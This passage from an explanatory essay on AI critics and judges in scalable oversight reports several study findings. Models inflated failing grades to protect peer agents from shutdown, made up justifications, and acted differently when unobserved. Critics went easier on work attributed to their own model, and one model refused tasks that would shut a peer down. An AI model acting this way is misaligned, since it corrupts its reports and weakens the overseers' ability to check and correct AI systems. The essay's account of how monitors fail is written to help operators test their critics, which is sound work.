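More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They come from different companies, so changing supplier does not guarantee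 different errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

Stronger models can both be wrong less often than weaker ones even when their errors are more correlated. Two strong judges with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong about 5% of the time. The five smaller open models that Hossain and colleagues tested for comparison were wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong about 16% of the time. A second opinion is less useful with the stronger models, however, because the second strong judge avoids about 40% of the first one's errors, while the second weak judge avoids about 53%.

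Mixing strong and weak judges made the errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added the five open models to a panel of six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly better than the six strong models but worse than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved on their own. An operator that tries to maximise the effective number may therefore end up with a worse check.

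### Counting with and without an answer key

Published correlations come from quiz questions and sentence pairs, which may be quite different from an operator's own task. To measure the overlap directly, the operator needs a set of changes whose faults it already knows. It runs each critic separately, so that neither sees the other's findings, and records which faults each one missed. Suppose each critic misses 40 of 200 faults, and 24 of the misses are the same. Both then miss 12% of the faults, compared with 4% if their misses were independent, so the correlation ρ is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate, and the true joint rate could be from 8% to 16%, for a correlation between about 0.2 and 0.8.

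When both critics are copies of one model, the operator needs repeated runs to tell whether they miss the same faults. Suppose a copy misses 20% of the faults in a single run. If every fault has a 20% chance of being missed each time, ten runs will catch nearly all of them. But if the model always misses the same 20%, ten runs will miss them too. The faults that no run reports are candidates for a shared blind spot, and adding more copies of the same critic will not help with them.

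The operator often has no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues developed a partial substitute that uses pairs of opposite claims. The operator asks each copy, on separate occasions, whether it accepts "this change can charge a customer twice" and whether it accepts "this change cannot charge a customer twice". Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both copies accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the operator doesn't know which one it is. The rate of errors the two share is at least the rate at which this happens.

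Gorbett and colleagues tried the check on 15 open models and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of their datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, depending on the dataset. Without using any answers, the check showed that at least 2–11% were false. It missed many shared errors because they are consistent. If both copies wrongly accept that the change cannot charge anyone twice and reject the opposite claim, their verdicts look the same as those of two copies that are right. The researchers prove that further analysis of the verdicts cannot raise this minimum unless the operator assumes something about which claims are true.

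They also trained a detector on examples of shared errors, using the models' internal activations as input. On familiar kinds of claims, it ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct agreement about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets this fell to 64–66%. So the consistency check is easy to run on live work and can warn an operator of a problem, but a good result does not show that the critics are independent. The operator still needs cases with known faults to show that.

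### When both sides are wrong

Two sides that share an error can still disagree. They can argue over two wrong answers, and the argument may mislead the judge. In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) had two copies of GPT-5-mini each write a program for the same task and defend it. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, judged the programs and could accept both, one or neither.

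The judge accepted incorrect programs 30% of the time when it saw only the programs, 39% when each copy also argued for its own program without answering the other, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 62% of the time after the separate arguments and 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Compared with showing the programs alone, the debates changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

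The 90% comes from one pair of models on one set of programming tasks, and some of it may be due to the tasks. In the original set, 171 of 1,140 tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Elasky and Nakasako used a repaired version, but wherever a test and its instructions still disagree, a sensible program can count as wrong. Still, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of their 16 comparisons, so the problem extends beyond the most extreme figure.

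The debate format seems to matter a good deal. In the later study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic had no rival answer to defend. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7–10 percentage points less often than under consultancy. A critic gives the judge a reason to reject a program, rather than a reason to choose between it and a rival's. The company also uses a critic, which is encouraging, but it should still test cases its critic is known to get wrong and compare the judge's verdicts with and without the critic's arguments.

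### Many pieces of evidence from one source

Shared errors can also occur within a single side's case, when several pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. This matters for prover-estimator debate, which its designers intended for flaws that neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both sides know that one of the claims is false. But they would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method does that in a reasonable time.

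In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then contests one of these estimates, saying whether it is too high or too low. The estimator can spread its doubt over all the smaller claims without finding a flaw in the argument. If the prover cannot locate the flaw either, it cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong.

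The drawback is that a true claim can also lose if it depends delicately on many uncertain parts. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes only slightly when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability for usefulness but not for safety, because without it a sound argument may fail, while an honest estimator can still beat a false argument.

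The 2025 version of the paper proposed making an argument stable by backing each smaller claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. This works well if the pieces of evidence err independently. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, quotes the researchers' admission that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", that is, by questioning the human judge. An independent student wrote the post without having a specialist check it, but its central argument is short enough to check by hand.

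Suppose the proposer supports its claim that retries are safe with eleven tests, each of which gives the wrong result 10% of the time. If the tests err independently, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. Now suppose that all eleven assume the bank replies within a second, and that this assumption fails 10% of the time. All the tests then go wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding a hundred more tests with the same assumption would not lower that rate. A judge who checks any one test will find an error rate of 10% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to compare several tests of the same claim, over many claims with known answers, and see whether they fail together.

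In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem and redefined stability so that it must hold however the errors of the parts are correlated. In one of their examples, two thirds of the published studies support a drug. They calculate that if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority view can have up to a 4% chance of being wrong, no matter how many studies there are. The new definition makes the guarantee safer but more demanding, because a prover can no longer bring the risk close to zero by adding evidence.

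### Errors the judge makes every time

Judges also share errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random noise in human answers from systematic error. An operator can reduce noise by repeating the question, but a systematic error recurs each time. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots.

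Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy, but a jury helps only if the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated. If nine jurors are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if a common bias makes each of them wrong 60% of the time on one kind of question, the majority is wrong about 73% of the time on those questions, which is worse than a single juror.

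Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured such a bias in 369 people. Each person read an AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The uncertainty range is wide (2.9 to 14.2 points), and none of the four devices had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater might have less influence.

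An operator can run the same test on its own judge, human or AI. The operator keeps the facts of a case fixed, adds jargon or padding first to the sound argument and then to the unsound one, and measures how much the verdicts change.

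## Checking whether an AI critic holds back

When the critic passes a change that charges customers twice, the operator counts one more missed fault, whether the critic couldn't detect the fault or could have detected it but didn't report it. The second case is *holding back*, which need not be deliberate. A critic also holds back if it would have reported the fault had the change appeared to be someone else's.

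The two problems need different remedies. A critic that cannot see a fault needs additional resources, such as a testing tool, the bank's technical documents or a model trained on other data. If a critic can detect faults but holds back, a replacement with the same instructions and reward rule may leave out the same faults.

### The relabelling test

An operator can often tell whether a critic is holding back or cannot see a fault by changing who appears to have written the work. The critic reviews each change four times, in separate sessions. In three of them, a note names a different author: the critic itself, a sibling model (another model from the same company), or a rival company's model. The fourth session has no note. A critic that cannot see a fault should miss it in all four sessions. If it reports the fault when there is no note but omits it when the note says the critic wrote the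 change, it was able to see the fault.

We have not yet found a published experiment that uses all four labels, so the counts below are invented. The payment company takes 100 changes with one known fault each and 100 sound changes.

| Label on the change | Faults reported (of 100) | False alarms (on 100 sound changes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 |
| The critic's own | 52 | 5 |
| A sibling model's | 61 | 7 |
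| A rival's | 75 | 24 |

The company should compare the results fault by fault. Suppose the critic reported 21 faults only in the unlabelled review and 3 only in the review under its own label. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so the company should repeat the unlabelled review. If the critic then misses 6 of the faults it reported the first time and reports 5 new ones, changes of that size are normal variation between runs.

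The false alarms help explain the differences. Under its own label, the critic found fewer faults and also raised fewer false alarms, so its threshold for objecting was apparently higher. Under the rival's label, it found 5 more faults than without a label but raised 14 more false alarms, which suggests harshness more than a better search. Without the unlabelled review, the company would see a gap of 23 faults between "own" and "rival" but could not tell whether leniency or harshness caused it.

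Suppose 20 faults went unreported under every label. The critic may have been unable to recognize them, or it may hold back regardless of who the author is. To help tell which, the company can ask a specific question about each change, such as what a certain line does if the bank's reply arrives after the retry. If the critic then describes the fault in 8 of the 20 cases, it had the knowledge but did not use it or did not report what it found. Finding the other 12 probably requires knowledge from another source. The company should also ask similar questions about changes without faults, to check whether the questions prompt the critic to invent them.

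### Labels and the critic's own earlier turn

Labeling work as the critic's own may not be enough to reveal leniency. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and actions taken with software tools. When a user presented insecure code in a new conversation, naming the model itself rather than another model as the author typically changed a model's average rating by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings were much more lenient when the code appeared in the model's own earlier turn, which implied that the model had written it. In one setting, this made the model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

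The model was lenient mostly toward bad work. In a fresh conversation, it rated a working software fix above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated its own fix in the next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. Letting the model reason at greater length did not consistently help.

The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the code. An operator could therefore miss the problem if it tests its critic only on a fixed set of changes written by others. The test should include changes written by the critic's own model and a fifth condition in which the change appears in the critic's earlier turn. If only that condition lowers the count, the operator can keep the critic and move reviews to a fresh session. Song's small experiment found no significant benefit from a fresh session, but Khullar and colleagues tested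 more models and a wider range of tasks.

Written labels have more effect on matters of taste. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements from the same pool of 200 sentences, so that writing style could not reveal who had made a selection. The models then judged one another's selections. Without labels, their preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good from bad. But judges gave scores 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when a note said "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, regardless of who had made the selection.

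Six of the ten judges raised scores when told the work was their own and lowered them when told it was another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another's. When the team repeated the test on research proposals, the effect on the overall score shrank to about 0.2 points out of ten, and the "own" label slightly lowered feasibility scores.

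Chae and colleagues leave open whether such labels matter for work with checkable answers. A critic can check whether a change could charge a customer twice, so the results on code are the better guide to that question. Deciding how serious a fault must be to block a release takes judgement, and a label could still sway the critic's decision.

### Leniency without a label

A critic may also be lenient towards its own model's work when nothing identifies the author. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge answers against pass-or-fail criteria that a program could check. They measured how often each judge passed a criterion that the answer had failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On programming problems,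 the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 for GPT-5, and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B, the last not clearly different from 1. 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so its high ratio probably reflects very few errors on other models' work. Judges also favoured other models from their own family.

On a test of following instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the favouritism on this test but did not remove it.

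These ratios do not prove that the judges were holding back, since a judge may be repeating its own mistake. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule this out by grouping the problems by how well all twelve judges handled them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But even within a group, the problems GPT-5 got wrong may be harder for it than for the other judges, so some of its apparent leniency could still be repeated error.

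Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a more direct check in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge favours the substitute as often as its own answer, the cause is uncertainty about the question rather than self-preference. When the team reran four earlier studies with this comparison, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference those studies had measured.

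For example, on a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being better, but it gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher. On open-ended requests, however, larger Qwen 2.5 models did show self-preference. None remained in the versions with up to 3 billion parameters, but 4.9 points remained at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. More capable critics may therefore have more real favouritism, though this evidence comes from one family of older models on one set of requests.

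The payment company can make the same substitution. It pairs faulty changes by its own model with changes by another supplier's model that contain the same fault, and removes the authors' names. If the critic misses the fault equally often in both, it probably lacks the knowledge to spot it. If it misses the fault only in its own model's code, it may be recognising the style or repeating the reasoning that produced the fault. Asking it a pointed question can help to show which.

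### When a low score shuts the other model down

Critics may also hold back because of what will happen to the model they are judging. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In the evaluator scenarios, each model had to grade another AI agent at a fictional company, and the agent would be shut down if it failed. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, describes two such tasks where an honest grade was a fail. The model scored 20 of the agent's outputs against a benchmark in one and graded a year of financial results in the other.

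Nobody told the models to protect the peer agent. They learned only how well they had worked with it before, from a company file or a stored memory that included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All eight models protected the peer in some way, such as by raising a failing score above the threshold. They protected even uncooperative peers, though less often than cooperative ones.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports rates as high as 99%. The highest rates come from scenarios in which the model could interfere with the shutdown itself, so they do not measure how often a critic inflates a grade.

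The models' written reasoning is the strongest evidence that they could see the faults. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner, and Gemini 3 Pro made up technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. Some models inflated grades only when they thought nobody was watching. A relabelling test that looks like an inspection could therefore miss the problem, so the operator should mix the test cases into ordinary work.

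Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete tasks that would shut the peer down. The operator then gets no grade, but it knows that something is wrong. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang ran similar tests on four models. Some overrode the task, some refused it and some complied fully. An operator can therefore solve this problem by changing models, if it tests the replacement first.

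It is unclear whether models favor peers from their own family, because the three kinds of peer differed in how well they had cooperated with the model, not in which family they came from. The replication compared AI peers with human employees who would lose their jobs after a low score, and the four models tested protected both to a similar extent. This counts against a special loyalty among AI systems, and a rival company's model may be just as reluctant as one from the same company to give a grade that ends another agent's work.

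The size of the effect is also uncertain. The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs in each condition, and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model. An operator should therefore repeat its own test after every update.

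According to the commentary *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, critics of the study suspect that the scenarios shaped the result, perhaps because the models recognised that they were in a simulation. The commentary quotes Potter's reply that the team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers. Possible explanations include role play and imitation of human behaviour in the training data. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports another possibility, that the models have a general aversion to harming other agents.

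An operator can act without knowing which explanation is right, because the scenarios depend on the critic knowing what happens after a low score. At the payment company, a rejected change goes back to the proposer. But if the company also used the critic's scores to decide which models to retire, it would recreate the conditions of the experiment. To test for an effect, the company could have the critic score the same work with and without a sentence about retirement. If the scores differ, the company should keep that information from the critic.

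### Opposition by assignment

A critic may also have to attack work that it considers sound. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue worse against their own beliefs. They put each of 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash five times, and treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They kept the 145 questions where rewording didn't change any model's answer. The models then debated in pairs before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three turns per side. In the version where both sides wrote at the same time, each model argued both positions on every question.

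All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, and the same was true in consultancy. This suggests that a model assigned to object will be less persuasive than one that actually disagrees. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for each side, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, with more cited evidence and more attacks.

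The judge's own beliefs may explain the conflict. When the sides wrote at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which model defended it. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, a model arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the judge's view, and may have won for that reason. The researchers did not measure the judge's beliefs, so they could not test this explanation. When the sides took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, so a critic that always speaks last may look more persuasive than its arguments warrant.

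When the models could choose a side, they often switched to the judge's side if the prompt described a judge who disagreed with them, but they rarely switched without that description. A critic told that the managers want a release may likewise drop an objection, so the operator should not tell it what the managers hope to hear.

Research on human groups shows that assigning someone to argue a position can affect the listeners. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on a compensation case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from what they believed about the speaker.

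*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of this kind, a devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for their original view. The paper's own experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the assigned view, one known to reject it and one whose view nobody knew. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. Even an advocate who believed the assigned position did worse, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect.

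If AI judges react the same way, a critic ordered to object will have less influence even when its objection is sound. A judge has good reason to discount the objection, because a critic that always objects gives no information merely by objecting. A critic that is free to agree, like the one Elasky and colleagues studied, avoids this problem. Applying the human result to AI judges is an inference, since Nemeth and colleagues studied people producing solutions, not a judge ruling on a single claim. The payment company can test whether its judge reacts this way by showing it the same critique with and without a note that the critic had to object, and counting the verdicts that change.

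### When to replace the critic

Replacing the critic makes sense when it misses a fault under every label and still cannot describe it after a pointed question, but another model finds it. If no available model finds the fault, the money is better spent on a testing tool or the missing technical documents.

If the critic's results differ between labels, it usually makes sense to try simpler changes before retraining. The operator can remove authors' names, start a fresh session, withhold what will happen to the proposer and allow the critic to agree, and then repeat the test. If the critic still spares its own model's work, the next step is to change the reward. Training can reward each real fault found equally, whoever wrote the code, and include plenty of the model's own faulty work. The DeepMind experiment suggests that sterner instructions alone may do little.

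The problem is more serious if there is evidence that the critic behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, because the operator can then no longer rely on its test results. If hiding the consequences from the critic does not stop this, the operator should take the critic out of service until retraining has fixed it or a tested replacement is ready.

In the invented example, the same model finds 70 faults instead of 52 when the "own" label is removed. When asked pointed questions, it also finds 8 of the faults it missed under every label. Finding the other 12 may take another model. A new critic that found all 12 but missed 20 of the 70 would make the check worse, so the company should first run it alongside the old one.

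## Choosing who appoints, pays and dismisses the advocates

Whoever can replace the critic has power over it. If the managers who want the payment change released also choose the critic, they can try one model after another and keep the one that objects least. They can weaken the criticism this way even if no critic fears being replaced. Public defence in the United States offers evidence on how much such powers matter, because jurisdictions differ in who appoints defence lawyers, how they are paid and who can dismiss them.

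### Every fifth murder defendant

In April 1993, Philadelphia began sending every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit office with salaried lawyers. Judges took turns choosing private lawyers for the other four, and the county paid for both. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared outcomes for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Whether a defendant was sent to the Defender Association depended on their order in a clerk's log book, which had nothing to do with the crime or the evidence, so any difference in outcomes between the two groups was probably due to their lawyers.

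Many defendants later changed lawyers. Some hired their own, and others had to leave the office because it had once represented a witness in the case. By the hearing at which Anderson and Heaton recorded each defendant's lawyer, the office represented 59.2% of the people first sent to it and 15.5% of the rest. Defendants who switched may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton grouped everyone by their original assignment in the log book and then corrected for the switching.

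For example, the share of defendants given life sentences differed by 6.7 percentage points between the two groups, and the share represented by the office's lawyers differed by 43.7 points. If the lawyers caused the whole difference in sentences, the corrected estimate is that having one lowers the risk of a life sentence by 6.7/0.437, or about 15 points. Adjusting for the charges, the defendant's age, past arrests and similar details raises the estimate to 16 points, a 62% reduction in the risk.

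| Outcome | First sent to an appointed lawyer | First sent to the office | Estimated effect of having the office's lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | 21 points higher |

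Anderson and Heaton report a 19% relative fall in murder convictions, but this is the least certain of the effects they report. Without the adjustments, the fall is 5 percentage points and could be due to chance. Even with them, it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes. The effects on life sentences and on time in prison, which fell by 24%, remain significant after that correction. The average sentence fell by 31%. Based on a study of Nevada defenders that Anderson and Heaton cite, a lawyer would need about 18 more years of experience to achieve the same reduction.

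The office's clients pleaded guilty more often than those of appointed lawyers. Anderson and Heaton's interpretation is that the office's lawyers persuaded them to admit lesser charges to avoid a murder conviction. Appointed lawyers took more cases to trial, but about as many of their clients were convicted of something. The payment company should therefore be wary of judging a critic's independence by how often or how fiercely it objects.

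These outcomes measure benefit to the defendant, not whether the court's verdicts were more accurate, which is what an operator wants from a critic. Better preparation probably helps with both, but a good lawyer can also win a client a lighter sentence than the client deserves.

### What else differed between the lawyers

The appointed lawyers may have done worse because they depended on judges. Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges, defenders and appointed lawyers, some of whom described how this could happen. Defence costs came out of the court's budget, and judges with crowded calendars wanted cases to move. A lawyer who asked for several experts and filed many motions used up the court's money and time, and might not get another appointment. Judges had also long used appointments to reward political supporters, though most of those interviewed thought this had become much less common.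 At least one appointed lawyer denied that these pressures affected the work.

The lawyers' pay also differed. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. An extra week of trial could therefore earn another $2,000, while an extra week of preparation earned nothing. The defence in a federal capital trial takes 1,889 hours on average. Two appointed lawyers sharing that much work in Philadelphia would have earned just over $2 an hour.

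The office's lawyers received salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and could use the office's own funds to hire experts. Appointed lawyers mostly practised alone and needed a judge's approval and funding for each expert. One appointed lawyer said a lawyer in this position comes to believe the defence case is stronger than it is.

These conditions all differed at once, so the lottery cannot separate their effects. Anderson and Heaton acknowledge this and suggest that private lawyers might do as well as the office if they worked in teams, had a financial reason to prepare, and could draw on funds that the judge did not control.

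San Francisco provides a partial test, because judges there do not choose the private lawyers. The local bar association keeps lists of lawyers who meet its standards and assigns them in rotation. State guidelines also call for pay comparable to that of salaried defenders. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov, 2022) compares co-defendants arrested for the same incident, which holds the crime and the police work constant. The public defender's office usually represents only one of them, because their interests may conflict, and private lawyers represent the others.

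The office's lawyer has about an hour before the hearing to choose which defendant to represent, and that choice could bias the comparison. The head of the office told Shem-Tov that it tried to take the person in the most trouble, while the bar association suspected it of taking the easier cases. Shem-Tov examined the records of 7,164 defendants and found no sign of either pattern in the charges, criminal histories, ages or races of those the office chose.

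Clients of the public defender's office were 22% less likely to receive a prison sentence than clients of court-appointed lawyers, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. They were also 6% less likely to be convicted, and their expected prison terms were about 10% shorter. California Policy Lab's *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?* found wider gaps in more serious cases and for people with longer criminal records. So appointed lawyers can do worse even when judges do not select them and the rules call for equal pay.

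Part of the reason may be who takes each job. The private lawyers had a median of 22 years' experience, compared with 6 for the office's lawyers, but the office's lawyers had attended more selective universities and handled many more of the cases in the data. Such differences accounted for nearly all of the gap in convictions and almost none of the gap in prison terms, though both estimates are imprecise. The office's lawyers also had checklists and colleagues to consult, and as a case went on, the office often passed it to a more experienced lawyer.

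The effects were smaller in San Francisco than in Philadelphia, as one would expect if judges' patronage and low fees partly caused appointed lawyers' worse results in Philadelphia. A study of federal courts that Anderson and Heaton cite also fits this explanation. Federal courts pay appointed lawyers by the hour, and public defenders there shortened sentences by 16%, about half the Philadelphia figure. But the Philadelphia cases were all murders, in which a lawyer may matter more.

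Evidence from Texas suggests that the terms of employment matter even when the lawyer stays the same. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) used court records to compare lawyers' results in cases the court had assigned to them with their results in cases where the client had hired them. Defendants with assigned lawyers usually do worse. Some of the gap came from differences between the cases, but much of it came from the same lawyers, with the same training and ability, getting worse results when assigned. An AI equivalent would be the same model weights working under different terms. However, hiring a lawyer privately changes who chooses, pays and can dismiss the lawyer all at once, so the study does not isolate the effect of any one of those powers.

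### Independence from judges and politicians

The American Bar Association wants defence lawyers to be independent of both judges and politicians. The first of its principles for public defence, in the 2002 wording, covers "the selection, funding, and payment of defense counsel". In *Polk County v. Dodson*, the Supreme Court had relied on professional rules to keep a county's defender independent of the county. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting alone, objected that the state fully funded the office and extensively regulated it. The bar association's principle addresses that objection by trying to change who holds those powers, so it relies less on lawyers to resist them.

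In *Public Defender Independence*, Bunin (2022) argues that neither a larger budget nor a limit on workloads makes a public defender's office independent. A chief defender who takes a position against the authority that funds and governs the office can still damage the office and lose the job. For Bunin, independence means being able to speak out against that authority without fear of retaliation.

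Some chief defenders have lost their jobs in this way. In February 2011, New Mexico's governor dismissed the state's chief public defender for suggesting that the office was underfunded, according to *Right to Counsel Services in the 50 States*. Joe's *How to Defend Public Defenders* describes the dismissal of the two most senior defenders in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. A letter from the county executive reportedly cited a brief they had filed in court as one reason. It also accused them of misusing resources by having interns search police officers' social media for racist remarks. One of the two called that accusation a pretext. Such cases show that the threat of dismissal is real, but they don't show how much it affects other defenders' work for their clients.

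A common remedy is to put a board between the defenders and the government. National standards call for several authorities to appoint its members, so that no branch of government has more control than the others. The rules for removing members matter just as much, because a board offers little protection if one official can dismiss all of it. In 2022 Oregon's chief justice dismissed the state's entire public defence commission (Patrice, 2022, *State Chief Justice Fires Entire Public Defense Commission*).

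There is also a case for a close tie between the defence and the courts. Guggenheim (2017) describes the defence system as the judiciary's investigative arm. Judges can investigate very little themselves, so they depend on defenders to check what the police and prosecutors have done. On this view, a judge has good reason to want a strong defence. But the judges in Philadelphia also had a budget to protect and a backlog to clear. Similarly, an operator needs a capable critic to tell it about double charges but also has a release date to meet.

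In *Structuring the Public Defender*, Joe examined how all 50 states organise public defence. Thirty-three place it under the executive branch, eleven under the judiciary and six under neither. Joe argues for the executive, although it seems the worst choice because it also prosecutes. One reason is that an office outside every branch may have less influence when agencies compete for money. Joe's argument depends on the state protecting defenders from the rest of the executive, with mixed boards to supervise them and safeguards like those inspectors general have.

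Inspectors general investigate the government departments they belong to. A US president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing a federal inspector general. This makes a dismissal slower and more embarrassing, but a president can ignore the requirement, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving the notice. Joe's proposal is still the most useful of these positions for a company that will not give up control of its critic, because it assumes that both sides belong to the same organisation.

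New Mexico's later experience shows the limits of protection from dismissal. In 2012, the year after the governor dismissed the chief defender, voters made the office independent, but the legislature still set its budget and the courts still sent it cases. By 2016 the office had too many cases to handle properly, and a judge held the chief defender in contempt of court for refusing new ones. The governor could no longer punish the office for saying that it lacked money, but the courts decided whether it could refuse cases, and they needed someone to take them.

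Other places let voters choose. San Francisco elects its public defender, so other officials could not simply dismiss the head of the office that Shem-Tov studied. That may have helped the office's clients, but the comparison with private lawyers cannot show whether it did. Elections also put pressure on public defenders, because most voters never expect to need one and many want tougher policies on crime. In 2008, a candidate endorsed by the police union beat the sitting public defender in Jacksonville, Florida.

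The client can also choose the advocate. In 2015, Comal County in Texas began to let defendants who could not afford a lawyer pick one from a list of qualified private lawyers, whom the county then paid. An evaluation by the Justice Management Institute found positive or neutral effects on the quality of representation, clients' satisfaction, case outcomes and cost. Defendants could also leave the choice to the court, so those who chose for themselves may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results. The findings are still encouraging for arrangements with a single payer, because the county let defendants choose their lawyers while it continued to pay them.

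### Who chooses the critic and writes its instructions

At the payment company, one release manager might hold all these powers over the critic. The company could divide them among several people without adding a second supplier. The lawyers' record is only indirect evidence of how much this would help, and it is stronger evidence for some powers than for others.

The comparison with human advocates is fairly strong for selection, because a manager can choose a lenient critic just as they could choose a quiet lawyer. Suppose one candidate finds 70 of 100 known faults and raises 10 false alarms on 100 sound changes, while another finds 50 and raises 4. A manager whose bonus depends on release dates notices the delays that the first candidate causes, but not the 20 extra faults that the second lets through. Someone with no stake in the release should therefore set the test that a critic must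 pass before seeing the candidates' results.

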